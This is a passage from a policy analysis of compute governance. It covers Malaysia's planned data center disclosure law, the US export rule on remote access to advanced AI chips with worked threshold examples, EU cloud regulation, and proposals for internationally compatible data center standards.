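The timetable is uncertain too. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027, subject to government approval, while the trade ministry says its disclosure requirements are already on the way. In November the trade ministry still lacked details of operators' customers in China. It was also waiting for Washington to clarify the US rule before formally notifying operators of it.

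In November, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating. A reporting duty that applied only to new applications would miss the sites that already have customers, so the law should give existing operators a deadline for their first report. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention a precedent in Norway, which requires operators to register and give basic details of their capacity and workloads. Johari also wants the United States to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips. This would take Washington very little effort and give Malaysian officials an independent list to compare with operators' reports.

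## The United States rule on remote access to chips abroad

While Malaysia prepares its disclosure law, its data centers already have to follow an American rule. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad that gives customers from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

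### Renting chips that a company can't buy

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip controls to third countries. Exporters needed a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. A Shenzhen company therefore couldn't buy H100s for a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur without a license. But it could apparently rent them from a Malaysian operator, because the operator owned the chips and kept them in its own building.

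BIS concluded in its guidance in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For example, a customer in Shenzhen can receive the results of a calculation without any chip crossing a border.

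Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review attributes this largely to data centers that served customers in China, though some of the chips were probably smuggled there.

In May 2025, before it restricted such rentals, BIS warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese customers was a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or work on weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that a foreign company that trained such models could be added to the Entity List. The warning gave cloud companies a reason to be careful about Chinese customers but didn't impose a general license requirement.

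### The tiers and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions and limits that depended on the destination:

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Unlimited, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country |
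| 23 arms-embargoed countries, including China, and Macau | BIS would normally refuse a license |
| All other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore | A default cap of 790 million TPP per country, with several exceptions |

A cap of 790 million TPP is enough for about 50,000 H100s, or six data centers the size of the hypothetical Malaysian site. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could get up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), companies with a universal authorization to build abroad would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

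The caps mainly limited how many chips a country could have. Small orders were exempt, but a large data center that served only Malaysian companies could still have used up much of the allowance. Industry and partner governments were protesting the rule when BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster.

The November rule has no national caps. If the Malaysian operator's customers were all Japanese and German, BIS could in principle license any number of chips for it. The drawback is that BIS now depends on the operator and its suppliers to find out who the customers are, while a national cap works even if the customers are unknown.

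### The test, condition by condition

The main license requirement applies when a transaction meets five conditions, which concern the chips, the data center, the customer, the amount of compute and the supplier's knowledge.

The rule covers the advanced chips that BIS already controls, servers containing them, and related software and technology. BIS kept an older provision that extends its authority to certain foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so the rule also covers Nvidia chips made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Another part of US export law can exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts, but a company that knows of the prohibited use can't rely on that exemption here. Such a company therefore can't avoid the rule by building H100s into a Malaysian server.

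This test applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, including those run by American operators. A site in Germany has to pass it just like one in Malaysia.

The customer or its ultimate parent must have its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. According to Katten, these countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cambodia, Iraq and Lebanon. The Indonesian start-up meets this condition because its parent is Chinese.

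BIS also wants suppliers to look at the customer's own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the restriction can apply if a customer from an unlisted country trains or helps train a model for a company from a listed country, or merely provides such a company with models. Read literally, this could affect the German software company if it sells its AI model to a factory in Shenzhen, because the 2,200 H100s it rents total 34.8 million TPP, almost three times the threshold. Counting only the chips that serve the factory would make more sense, but someone would have to work out how many chips that is.

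The fourth condition is access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (at least 758 H100s) at one data center or across linked sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

Finally, the party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must know that they are going to such a data center. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so the party can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking where the chips are going.

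If all five conditions apply, the party needs a license and can't use any of the usual license exceptions. BIS decides case by case, which is more flexible but less predictable than the Diffusion Rule's near-automatic refusal for listed countries.

### Three linked sites

Suppose a cloud company has linked data centers in Tokyo, Osaka and Fukuoka, and each gives the same Chinese-owned customer 300 H100s. For one site, the calculation is:

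300 chips × 15,832 TPP = 4,749,600 TPP

For all three, it is:

3 × 4,749,600 = 14,248,800 TPP

None of the sites would reach the threshold alone, but together they exceed it by about 2.2 million TPP. A supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a license for its next shipment of controlled chips, even if it sells only to the Osaka site. The result changes if the customers or connections are different:

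| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License under the data center test? |
|---|---|---|
| One customer, 300 H100s at each of three linked sites | 14.2 million | Yes |
| One customer, 300 H100s at each of three sites that aren't linked | 4.7 million per site | No |
| One customer, 757 H100s across the linked sites | 11.98 million | No |
| Three unrelated Chinese customers, each with 300 H100s at a different linked site | 4.7 million each, or 14.2 million together | Unclear |

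The last row matters a lot for operators with many small customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear whether they must add up the compute of separate customers. The rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If the total counts, 40 Chinese firms that rent 20 H100s each would put an operator over the limit, although none of them could train a large model on its own. If each customer counts separately, an operator could rent every chip in the building to such firms. Counting each customer separately, but adding up all the subsidiaries of one ultimate parent, would better fit the aim of limiting large training runs.

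The definition of linked sites is hard to apply too. Almost every cloud company connects its data centers by network, and many back up data from one site to another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves customers from listed countries. An operator might stop those customers from running one job across all three sites. BIS would then have to decide whether the sites are still linked, and an inspector would need to see the network settings as well as the customer contracts.

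### Sellers must ask about their customers' customers

BIS expects chip and server suppliers to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and to be able to show it to the agency. The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries, which is broader than the headquarters test. For example, the supplier has to know about a Cayman Islands company's influential shareholder in Shanghai even if the company has no Chinese parent. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop customers from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

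If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The Malaysian site's operator might not know who rents 1,000 chips through its Singapore reseller, but being unable to answer counts the same as refusing. The server maker would then have to get the names some other way, apply for a license or cancel the sale.

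This presumption is probably the strongest part of the rule. BIS doesn't have to find hidden customers, because operators and resellers that want more chips have a commercial reason to name their customers. But the supplier also wants to make the sale and may accept a file that looks complete but leaves out the customer behind a reseller. BIS would need to check some of these files against the data center's bills and chip-hours.

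Jones Day explains that a supplier shipping chips without a license must also warn the recipient that a license will be necessary if the chips later provide more than 12 million TPP to covered customers, and that whoever makes that change must apply for it.

### When the chips are already installed

The rule can apply even if no chip moves. Suppose the German software company leaves the Malaysian site, and the operator rents 800 of its H100s to a second Chinese-owned start-up. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs a license.

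What this means for landlords is less clear. YTL, the landlord in the Johor case, has argued that the rule doesn't apply to its colocation business. The Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty on the owner or operator of the overseas data center, or on another party that makes the transfer. YTL doesn't assign chips to customers, which supports its argument, but a company that runs the building could also count as the data center's operator. The final rule could settle this by naming the party that controls customers' access to the chips.

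Data centers that already served covered customers before the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a license to continue serving them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and points out that applying by then isn't enough. An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide.

The 90-day provision refers to a "significant volume" of compute without defining it. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12-million threshold. If so, the Malaysian operator could continue without a license by withdrawing 43 of the start-up's 800 H100s, as long as it had no other covered customers. BIS warns that sites without a license will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift. The threat is therefore mainly to an operator's future supply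 of chips, which matters more to operators that want to expand.

### The exception for recommender systems

An operator doesn't need a license to provide compute for a commercial recommender system, a program that ranks or suggests products or content using data such as users' behavior. The system that chooses videos for TikTok might qualify for this exception. The exception requires a report to BIS and doesn't cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

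BIS justifies the exception by saying that recommending products or videos doesn't pose the same threat to national security. However, a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and later to train a chatbot. BIS would have to rely on the customer's declaration unless an auditor or protected hardware can check what the chips are running.

Law firms also describe the exception differently. Holland & Knight describes an exemption for compute provided exclusively for a recommender, while WilmerHale describes one for data centers that provide compute only for that purpose. A Chinese company might rent 600 H100s for recommendations and another 600 for a language model. If BIS exempts the first group, the remaining 600 total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the mixed use disqualifies the whole arrangement, all 1,200 count, for a total of 19 million TPP.

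### BIS's new reading of the 2023 control

In the preamble to the November rule, BIS maintains that the older control on chips "for an entity" from a listed country has always covered cases in which such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user of a data center. The main user is one that takes more than 50% of the total compute.

This older control has no minimum size. A Chinese company using 60 of the 100 H100s at a small site would have less than a million TPP, far below the new threshold, but more than half of the site's compute. By contrast, the Indonesian start-up's 800 chips exceed 12 million TPP but are only 10% of the Malaysian site's total.

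BIS's reading could have serious consequences for large clusters. In March 2026, press reports treated Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance as lawful. If ByteDance used most of the cluster, under that reading the chips would have needed a license all along. BIS might also consider a customer an indirect purchaser if its advance commitment paid for the chips, as Alibaba's allegedly did in Johor. The agency tells companies that violated the control to disclose the violation voluntarily.

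Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The phrase "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity", so BIS's reading is possible. But National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented compute, and BIS hadn't withdrawn its earlier opinions that providing computing capacity lay outside its rules. BIS's May 2025 warning treated some rentals as suspicious, which would be odd if many of them were already illegal. The warning could have been aimed at customers with less than half of a site, but BIS could easily have mentioned the stricter rule for those with more.

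Even supporters of the new rule say it closes a loophole. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said China had exploited such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest rentals were already illegal. BIS would have a stronger case against companies that continue such rentals after November than against those that relied on its earlier guidance.

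### Licenses for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Holland & Knight also describes a licensing requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

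The Malaysian operator therefore needs a license for new H100s even if all its customers are Japanese. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS reviews the application by considering US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. A careful operator in a country with weak controls could therefore lose business because of its government's record.

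Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this country license, as long as the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report must name the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, and give the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. If Amazon owned the Malaysian hall, it could import chips more easily than the Singapore company. But Amazon would still need a license under the data center test if it gave covered customers more than 12 million TPP.

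This advantage depends on a company's nationality, like the Diffusion Rule's preference for companies from friendly countries. BIS could reduce the advantage by giving faster approval to any operator that reports the same information and passes an independent audit.

### What the rule doesn't cover

The rule's most obvious omission is the United States itself, where the chips have never been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't apply to compute rented there. The Indonesian start-up could therefore rent 800 H100s in Virginia instead of in Malaysia without a license under this rule, though other US restrictions might still apply.

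This is a large gap if the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models, but it makes more sense if the aim is to bring their computing under US supervision, because American officials can demand records from a provider in Virginia and order it to cut the customer off. Identity checks on foreign cloud customers would help officials find these companies, but the proposal to require them has been pending since 2024.

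The rule also can't cover chips outside US jurisdiction. Foreign-brand chips often fall within that jurisdiction, because the factories that make them depend on American technology. BIS said in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked violating US export rules. An operator might still buy such chips and bet that Washington couldn't enforce those rules. As Chinese manufacturers improve, a rule based on American technology will apply to a smaller share of the world's compute.

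Customers can also use finished models without renting chips. The rule ends the Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights, so a Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia before the deadline can take the weights home and run them on its own hardware.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives it power over goods, software and technology. Renting out computing time is a service, and WilmerHale questions whether the law lets BIS control that service when a non-American company provides it abroad.

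BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The control ties the license to the physical chip, either when a company exports it or when someone changes its use. BIS's argument seems fairly strong for new shipments, since governments have long restricted how buyers may use sensitive goods. It is weaker for an operator that bought its chips years ago and signs a new customer, because only a service contract changes.

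BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act gives its critics another argument. The bill would extend the 2018 law to foreign adversaries' use of chips and other technology through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed new legislation. That isn't conclusive, since agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, to avoid lawsuits. The bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

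A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 law exempts BIS's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal regulations, though a company could still contest the agency's authority when defending against a penalty. Many operators will probably comply without waiting for a ruling because they need more American chips.

Congress could resolve much of the dispute with another bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. In November, lawmakers were considering adding parts of it to the annual defense bill. A permanent ban would give operators more certainty than case-by-case licenses, but it would be harder for BIS to adjust as today's most advanced chips become ordinary.

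### Reactions in Malaysia, China and the industry

Malaysia chose to cooperate, and Trade Minister Johari said on 18 November that the rules would give investors clear direction, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said that day that he would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services for third parties. Operators had to start complying on 19 November even if Washington had not yet replied.

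Johari also said it was unclear how the rules would affect individual companies' financing. The effect could be significant for operators that borrow against customer contracts, because a bank may lend less against a Chinese customer's contract that depends on a US license, or wait for BIS to decide. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and analysts told CNA that tighter scrutiny could slow the sector's growth.

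Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the method for adding up linked sites as well as on the threshold. The method needs to be clearer because operators must be able to calculate their total to know whether they are complying. Customer identity will be harder to settle in a comment letter, since operators want confidentiality and BIS won't accept confidentiality as an excuse.

China's foreign ministry has called recent US measures an abuse of export controls. US policy has been inconsistent. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the model the government had agreed to let it sell there. Still, the government was willing to let Alibaba own 75,000 chips, yet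 it now requires a license before a data center abroad can rent the company 758 H100s. The two policies can be consistent only if BIS judges each license by the chip's capability and the customer's purpose.

BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a worse status in the US export control system. It may add companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. Import restrictions could cost Malaysia far more than losing the business of a few data centers. BIS hasn't specified how it would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that lacks the records to detect it.

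## Making national standards compatible

The operator of the hypothetical Malaysian site could soon have to report the same 8,000 chips to both Malaysia and the United States, and it may also have duties in the EU because of its German customer. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between countries' rules. This is supposed to ease trade, help new companies enter a market, and stop multinationals from choosing the most convenient regulator. Governments can agree to use the same units, use the same report form, accept each other's audits, or enforce the rules together, and each of these requires them to give up more independence than the one before.

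### Four degrees of compatibility

Sharing definitions and units demands the least from governments. They would have to agree on what counts as one chip, when two sites are linked and how to find a customer's ultimate parent. Nvidia's GB200, for example, combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor, so a declaration of 1,000 GB200s could mean 1,000 AI chips or 2,000. If Malaysia and the United States count differently, their totals will differ by about 36 million TPP, three times the US threshold, even though no chip is missing. Each government could keep its own thresholds, but an agency such as BIS could no longer change the TPP formula without consulting other governments. Faveri and colleagues studied earlier efforts in fields such as nanotechnology and concluded that definitions and measurements should be settled early.

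A shared report format requires agreement on what operators report, when, and who may read it. An entry for each large customer could give its ultimate parent, its chips by model, the dates and the chip-hours. The entry for the Indonesian start-up would show Malaysia that the company rents 800 GPUs. BIS could use it to calculate the chips' combined TPP, 12.7 million, and a safety regulator would see about 7 million H100-hours a year, roughly what a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes. Governments would have to give up their own forms and some control over the information, since a file in a common format is easy to forward. They could limit that loss of control by giving each authority only the fields that its law entitles it to see. Some fields would remain national. For example, the monthly US reports must include each product's American export classification, according to National Law Review.

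Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's audits. The countries have to agree on who may audit, how many chips to sample, which failures make a site lose its certificate, and what happens to an auditor who misses something. They also give up the right to insist on their own inspectors. Operators may then look abroad for lenient auditors, such as those who sample 29 chips instead of 294. Each government should therefore keep the right to repeat a few foreign audits and to suspend recognition if the results differ.

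Joint enforcement requires common offenses, deadlines for answering each other's requests, and an agreed response, such as a halt to chip deliveries. It is the hardest arrangement to accept because a government may have to act against one of its own companies on foreign evidence. The three governments that looked into Megaspeed were far from such an arrangement. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that Johari, Malaysia's trade minister, said US authorities could always check with his government for confirmation. That offer is useful only if Malaysia has the records, and its Digital Ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could be used against re-exports of restricted chips.

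Governments don't have to take these steps in order. For example, the United States and Malaysia could jointly prosecute false customer declarations long before either trusts the other's auditors.

### One data center under three sets of rules

The table applies US, Malaysian and EU rules to the invented site. Malaysian ministers have announced the duties to report chips, customers and electricity, but the law isn't in force yet.

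| Subject | United States | Malaysia | European Union | Could one record or check serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Models and TPP | Number of imported GPUs under US export controls | No duty for a site outside the EU | Yes, one inventory by serial number |
| Customers' owners | Direct or indirect ownership or control by parties in listed countries | Customer information, with no published size threshold | No general duty | Yes, one check that meets the US requirements |
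| Electricity | No general duty | Electricity use | Energy reports, only from sites in the EU | Yes, one set of meter readings |
| Security | Possible condition of a license | Extra duties if the government designates the site as critical | Risk management and incident reports, if the operator offers its services in the EU | Mostly, one audit with national annexes |
| Training compute | No general duty | None announced | The developer's duty, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, the operator's usage records |
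| Customers' names | Suppliers and BIS may need them | The trade ministry wants them | Data protection law can restrict transfers of personal data | Only partly |
| The start-up's 800 chips | License required | No ban announced | No ban | No |

A single inventory, ownership check and audit could thus cover most of the duties. The inventory would have to list every chip, even though Malaysia plans to ask only about those under US controls. The ownership check would have to follow the strictest rule.

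The operator could also answer each authority's question without handing over the whole file. An accredited checker might tell BIS only that customers from listed countries have access to 12.7 million TPP, and name the start-up if BIS asks. But BIS currently expects chip suppliers to keep records of a data center's customer checks, so it would have to say that the checker's certificate is enough.

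The last row shows a difference in policy, which a shared form cannot remove. The operator can obey all three governments by getting a US license or dropping the start-up, because neither Malaysia nor the EU requires it to serve that customer. If one government prohibited what another required, the operator could not obey both. This could happen here because the start-up's parent is Chinese, and China adopted rules in 2021 that allow its government to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. A common standard could avoid part of this problem by covering only facts, such as who owns a customer and how many chips it uses, and letting each government decide whom to exclude.

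### What EU law requires of data centers

The EU has tried to make cloud rules compatible among 27 countries, but only some of its laws bind data centers.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires data center and cloud providers to manage security risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. They answer to the member state where they have their main establishment, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed, including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026). A company with its head office in Ireland and data halls in Finland and Spain therefore deals with one supervisor. A Malaysian operator would have to appoint a representative in the EU if it offered its services there, though having one German customer may not be enough to count. The directive doesn't require providers to find out who owns their customers. A separate energy law requires data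 centers in the EU to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment.

The EU's certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, is not yet binding on anyone. In June 2024, officials withdrew a draft from a vote because member states disagreed about sovereignty criteria, as Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* reported. A final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). Certification would be voluntary unless another EU or national law required it. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that work on the scheme should resume, and that under a proposed reform the EU's cybersecurity agency would normally have one year to draft a scheme.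 That would be a big change, since only one scheme for any product or service had been adopted since the framework began in 2019, according to CADE's *European Commission prepares overhaul of the EU Cybersecurity Act*.

The sovereignty dispute has moved to another law, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The act, proposed on 3 June, would create four assurance levels for cloud providers that sell to EU institutions and public bodies. A provider with only private customers would not need any of them. The act was still a proposal in August, when Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) appeared.

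The proposal is worth studying anyway because it sets out mutual recognition step by step:

1. For the lowest level, the provider assesses itself. For the other three, it pays an independent auditor, whose fee can't depend on the result and who can't have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months.
2. The authority in the provider's home country has 60 days to assess the evidence.
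3. If that authority intends to approve the provider, the other member states have 60 days to object. If none does, the approval applies throughout the EU.
4. If an objection can't be resolved, the Commission makes a binding decision.

A public register would list approved services and keep any revocation visible for five years. The third step is probably the weak point, because an authority too busy to read the file approves it by not responding. The fourth step is hard to copy outside the EU, since Malaysia, Singapore and the United States share no institution that could overrule them.

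The AI Act places its duties on developers. If the Japanese drug company trained a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP in Malaysia and sold it in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The company would probably put security requirements into its contract with the Malaysian operator, so the law could affect the site indirectly. But the operator would not have to report to the Commission.

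### Who could run a common standard

| Body | Speed | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | About three years for a typical new standard | National standards bodies, including those of the United States, China and Malaysia | Can publish voluntary standards, including rules for auditors |
| ITU | Months to years | 194 countries | Can issue recommendations, which bind nobody unless a country adopts them |
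| A new treaty body | Probably a decade or more | Countries that ratify the treaty | Whatever the treaty allows, possibly including inspections |
| A club of chip-producing and hosting states | Perhaps one or two years | By invitation | Members could recognize each other's audits and withhold chips from sites that fail |

The figures for the last two rows are guesses, but the first of the two has some historical basis. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took another four years to enter into force.

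Neither ISO nor ITU includes Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced AI chips. A club could include Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, but probably not China, so it could do little about chips that China makes and uses itself.

ISO and IEC could write the standard, and a club could make compliance a condition for buying chips. This combination seems the most promising because companies already know how to work with ISO audits and the club would supply the penalties. Thresholds change too fast for ISO, so the standard should contain only the methods, such as how to count chips and trace owners, and the club could set the thresholds.

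### The Compute Coalition and a European objection

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) propose a club of this kind in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They start from the estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025 and China had 14%. They don't think the United States can keep that lead alone, because its power grid is short of capacity, local opposition to data centers is growing, and some customers need computers nearby. They also don't want it to rely on the Gulf states, which build fast but have close ties to China and are in a dangerous region. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

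They propose a loose network of democracies without a formal organization or agreement on every question of AI policy. Its members could:

- speed up the security screening of each other's investments in AI infrastructure
- accept each other's safety tests of AI systems
- adopt common rules for transparency, outside testing and incident reports
- get preferential access to chips in return for keeping to shared standards, for example on data center security

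The last idea resembles the AI Diffusion Rule, except that the United States would negotiate the terms with its allies. Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary from 2023 to 2025, when the department wrote that rule.

The main benefit of membership would be faster approval. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center in the United States $543 million over its life, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. They acknowledge that the model depends on assumptions about future chip prices that nobody can check yet. But if it is even roughly right, operators would accept a lot of auditing to get approved sooner.

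The proposal is mostly about building capacity and has little detail on oversight. It doesn't specify who would audit data centers, whether operators must identify their customers, or what would happen to a member that ignored violations. It also bases membership on democracy, which is a poor guide to where oversight is needed. None of the ten countries in the financial model is in Southeast Asia, where the US government sees some of the highest risk of chip diversion.

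European officials see the same dependence as a risk to Europe. In its June proposal, the Commission notes that three non-European companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market, and that European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It worries that foreign laws could force the three companies to hand over data, or that a foreign government's decision could interrupt their services.

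Under the proposal, a provider controlled from outside the EU could reach the third of the four assurance levels only if its home country met six conditions. For example, the country's market would need to be open to European cloud companies. The country also couldn't have measures that force a provider to disrupt its service or to apply sanctions or embargoes that EU or national law doesn't consider legitimate.

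This condition is hard to reconcile with a club whose main penalty is withholding chips. The United States wants its partners to use American technology partly because it can then cut off customers who break its rules. The Commission wants public bodies to avoid suppliers whose governments can cut them off in this way. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recognize this tension and warn that "extraterritorial regulation with sweeping compliance burdens" could disrupt the coalition. The November rule on remote access arguably fits that description.

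A compromise might limit members' grounds for withholding chips. They could agree, for example, to act only after a failed audit or proven diversion, and to give a site 90 days to correct the problem. Washington could then no longer act on suspicion alone, as it did when it put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

### How well earlier agreements worked

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the common rules against money laundering, has the strongest method of enforcement, because its members review each other's rules and publish a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, where the Malaysian site's broker is based, was on the list for two years and left it in 2024 after a series of reforms.

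The Task Force has changed laws more than behavior. In its own 2022 review, 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% in 2012, but only 9% were effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind companies. This is discouraging because data centers would also have to trace the owners of companies. Peer reviewers for a compute standard should therefore use shell companies to test operators, in addition to reading the statutes.

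In a way, the United States has already drawn up a list of its own by requiring licenses for advanced chips that go to Malaysia and four other countries. But it wrote the list alone, and there is no peer review for the listed countries to pass. Publishing the steps that would get a country removed would give Malaysia a clearer reason to improve its controls.

The Common Criteria are the closest precedent for mutual recognition of certificates. A laboratory tests a security product such as a smart card, a national body certifies it, and the other member countries accept the certificate. Malaysia and Singapore both issue these certificates. Europe has used the Common Criteria for almost 30 years, according to the European Commission's *Cybersecurity certification framework*, and the first EU-wide certification scheme is based on them.

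The system has lasted, and companies don't have to repeat the same tests in every country. But the members' trust in each other has been limited. They originally recognized certificates up to the fourth of seven testing levels. Since 2014, they have generally recognized only the first two, unless they have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. For data centers, this suggests that governments will accept a foreign chip count if everyone uses the same sampling method, but may not accept a foreign auditor's judgment that a site's security is "adequate".

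It is less clear that certificates made products safer. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that the American scheme lacked measures of its effectiveness. In 2017, researchers discovered that certified chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years, including those in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. A data center is harder to certify than a chip because its machines and customers keep changing.

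The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among 42 countries. Its members agree on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, and tell each other about some of the exports they refuse, but each country makes its own licensing decisions. The lists have been very successful as a common vocabulary, and even Malaysia and Singapore, which aren't members, largely follow them in their own control lists.

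The Wassenaar Arrangement makes decisions by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has struggled to add new technologies to its control lists. In 2024, the United States and several allies began to control items such as quantum computers through parallel national rules instead. The US controls on AI chips were never on the Wassenaar lists. A club for compute should not give every member a veto, because one member could then block new controls in the same way.

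### Relocation, incumbents and sovereignty

If some countries adopt strict standards, data centers may move to others. US chip controls have already led companies to build data centers in neighboring countries to serve Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. An operator with only Japanese customers could now avoid the US license requirement for Malaysia by building in the Philippines, which isn't one of the five countries covered, though the Commerce Secretary could add it.

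Moving is less attractive if the rules are attached to the chips, as the US test for remote access is, because they then apply in the Philippines too. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $178 million, slightly more than a moderate tariff on its servers. An audit would cost far less. A country that audits sites during construction would therefore lose few of them, but one that makes them stand idle until an inspector is free could lose many.

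Standards can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose that compliance costs $1 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the Malaysian site earns up to $140 million a year, and compliance would take less than 1% of that. A site with 400 H100s earns at most $7 million, and compliance would take 14% of that. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to the committees that write the standards.

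Exempting small sites solves most of this problem, and a site with 400 H100s would fall below the US threshold of 12 million TPP anyway. The EU proposal lets small and medium-sized providers declare that they meet the lowest level, and all member states automatically accept the declaration. Self-declaration may be good enough for basic security but not for ownership checks, because a small provider could depend on a single Chinese customer for most of its income. Compatible rules would also help small companies, which can't afford a separate audit for every country.

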